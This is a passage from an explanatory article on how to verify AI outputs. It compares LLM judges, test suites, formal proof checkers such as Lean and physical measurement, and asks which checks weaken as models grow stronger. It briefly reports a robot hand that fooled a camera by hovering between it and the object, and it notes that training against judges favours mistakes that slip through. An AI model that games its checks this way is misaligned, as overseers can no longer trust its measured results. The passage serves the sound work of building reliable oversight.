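Using a better judge helped only on some problems. On problems that the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts on average, judges that were better at solving problems were also steadily better at judging answers. On harder mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, judging accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for judging the strongest models' answers.

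Harder problems mainly made the judges reject more correct answers. Zhou's team thinks judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that solves it incorrectly will reject a correct answer. If so, these judges have little advantage over a solver, because they are doing the same work.

None of these models had trained against the judges, so the errors that got through were ordinary mistakes, not evidence that stronger models had learned to deceive. Training against the judges would favour whichever mistakes passed reliably, which makes the figures for unaided judges more worrying as a starting point. The models are old now, and newer judges would presumably catch many of these errors. But newer models also attempt harder problems, and a developer would have to measure the judge again on those.

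### Which checks weaken?

The Qwen team's view that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers holds for any check that relies on how answers usually look or on a sample of what they do. These checks include learned judges, fixed test suites and people given three minutes per answer. How often they accept wrong answers depends on which model wrote the answers, so a rate measured on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

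A formal proof checker such as Lean's kernel is different because it applies the same rules to every proof, whether a student or a superhuman system wrote it. A stronger prover can prove more theorems without making the kernel less reliable, unless it finds a software bug that weaker provers missed. Such a checker suits tasks like proving a theorem whose formal statement experts have already confirmed.

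Physical measurement has the same advantage when the measured quantity is what people want. Google could measure how much computing capacity AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered, and the effect of a more ingenious rule would not have been harder to measure. But a measurement is reliable only while the system can't interfere with the instrument or the conditions, as the robot hand did by hovering between the camera and the object. Accurate measurement also doesn't correct a bad choice of quantity, such as the height of the Lego block.

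Many tasks combine parts that suit each view. A software developer can measure a program's speed and perhaps formally prove a few of its properties, but a judge still has to decide whether it is pleasant to use. The part that can be formally proved may grow as models improve. *LLM verification* suggests asking the model that produces an answer to also supply a Lean proof, a set of tests or a checklist for another model to go through. A stronger system may be able to write a proof that a weaker one can't, so greater capability can make some work easier to check.

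This is Christiano's policy of sending back whatever one can't confirm, applied to the form of the answer. Someone still has to check that the proof, tests or checklist covers what they wanted.
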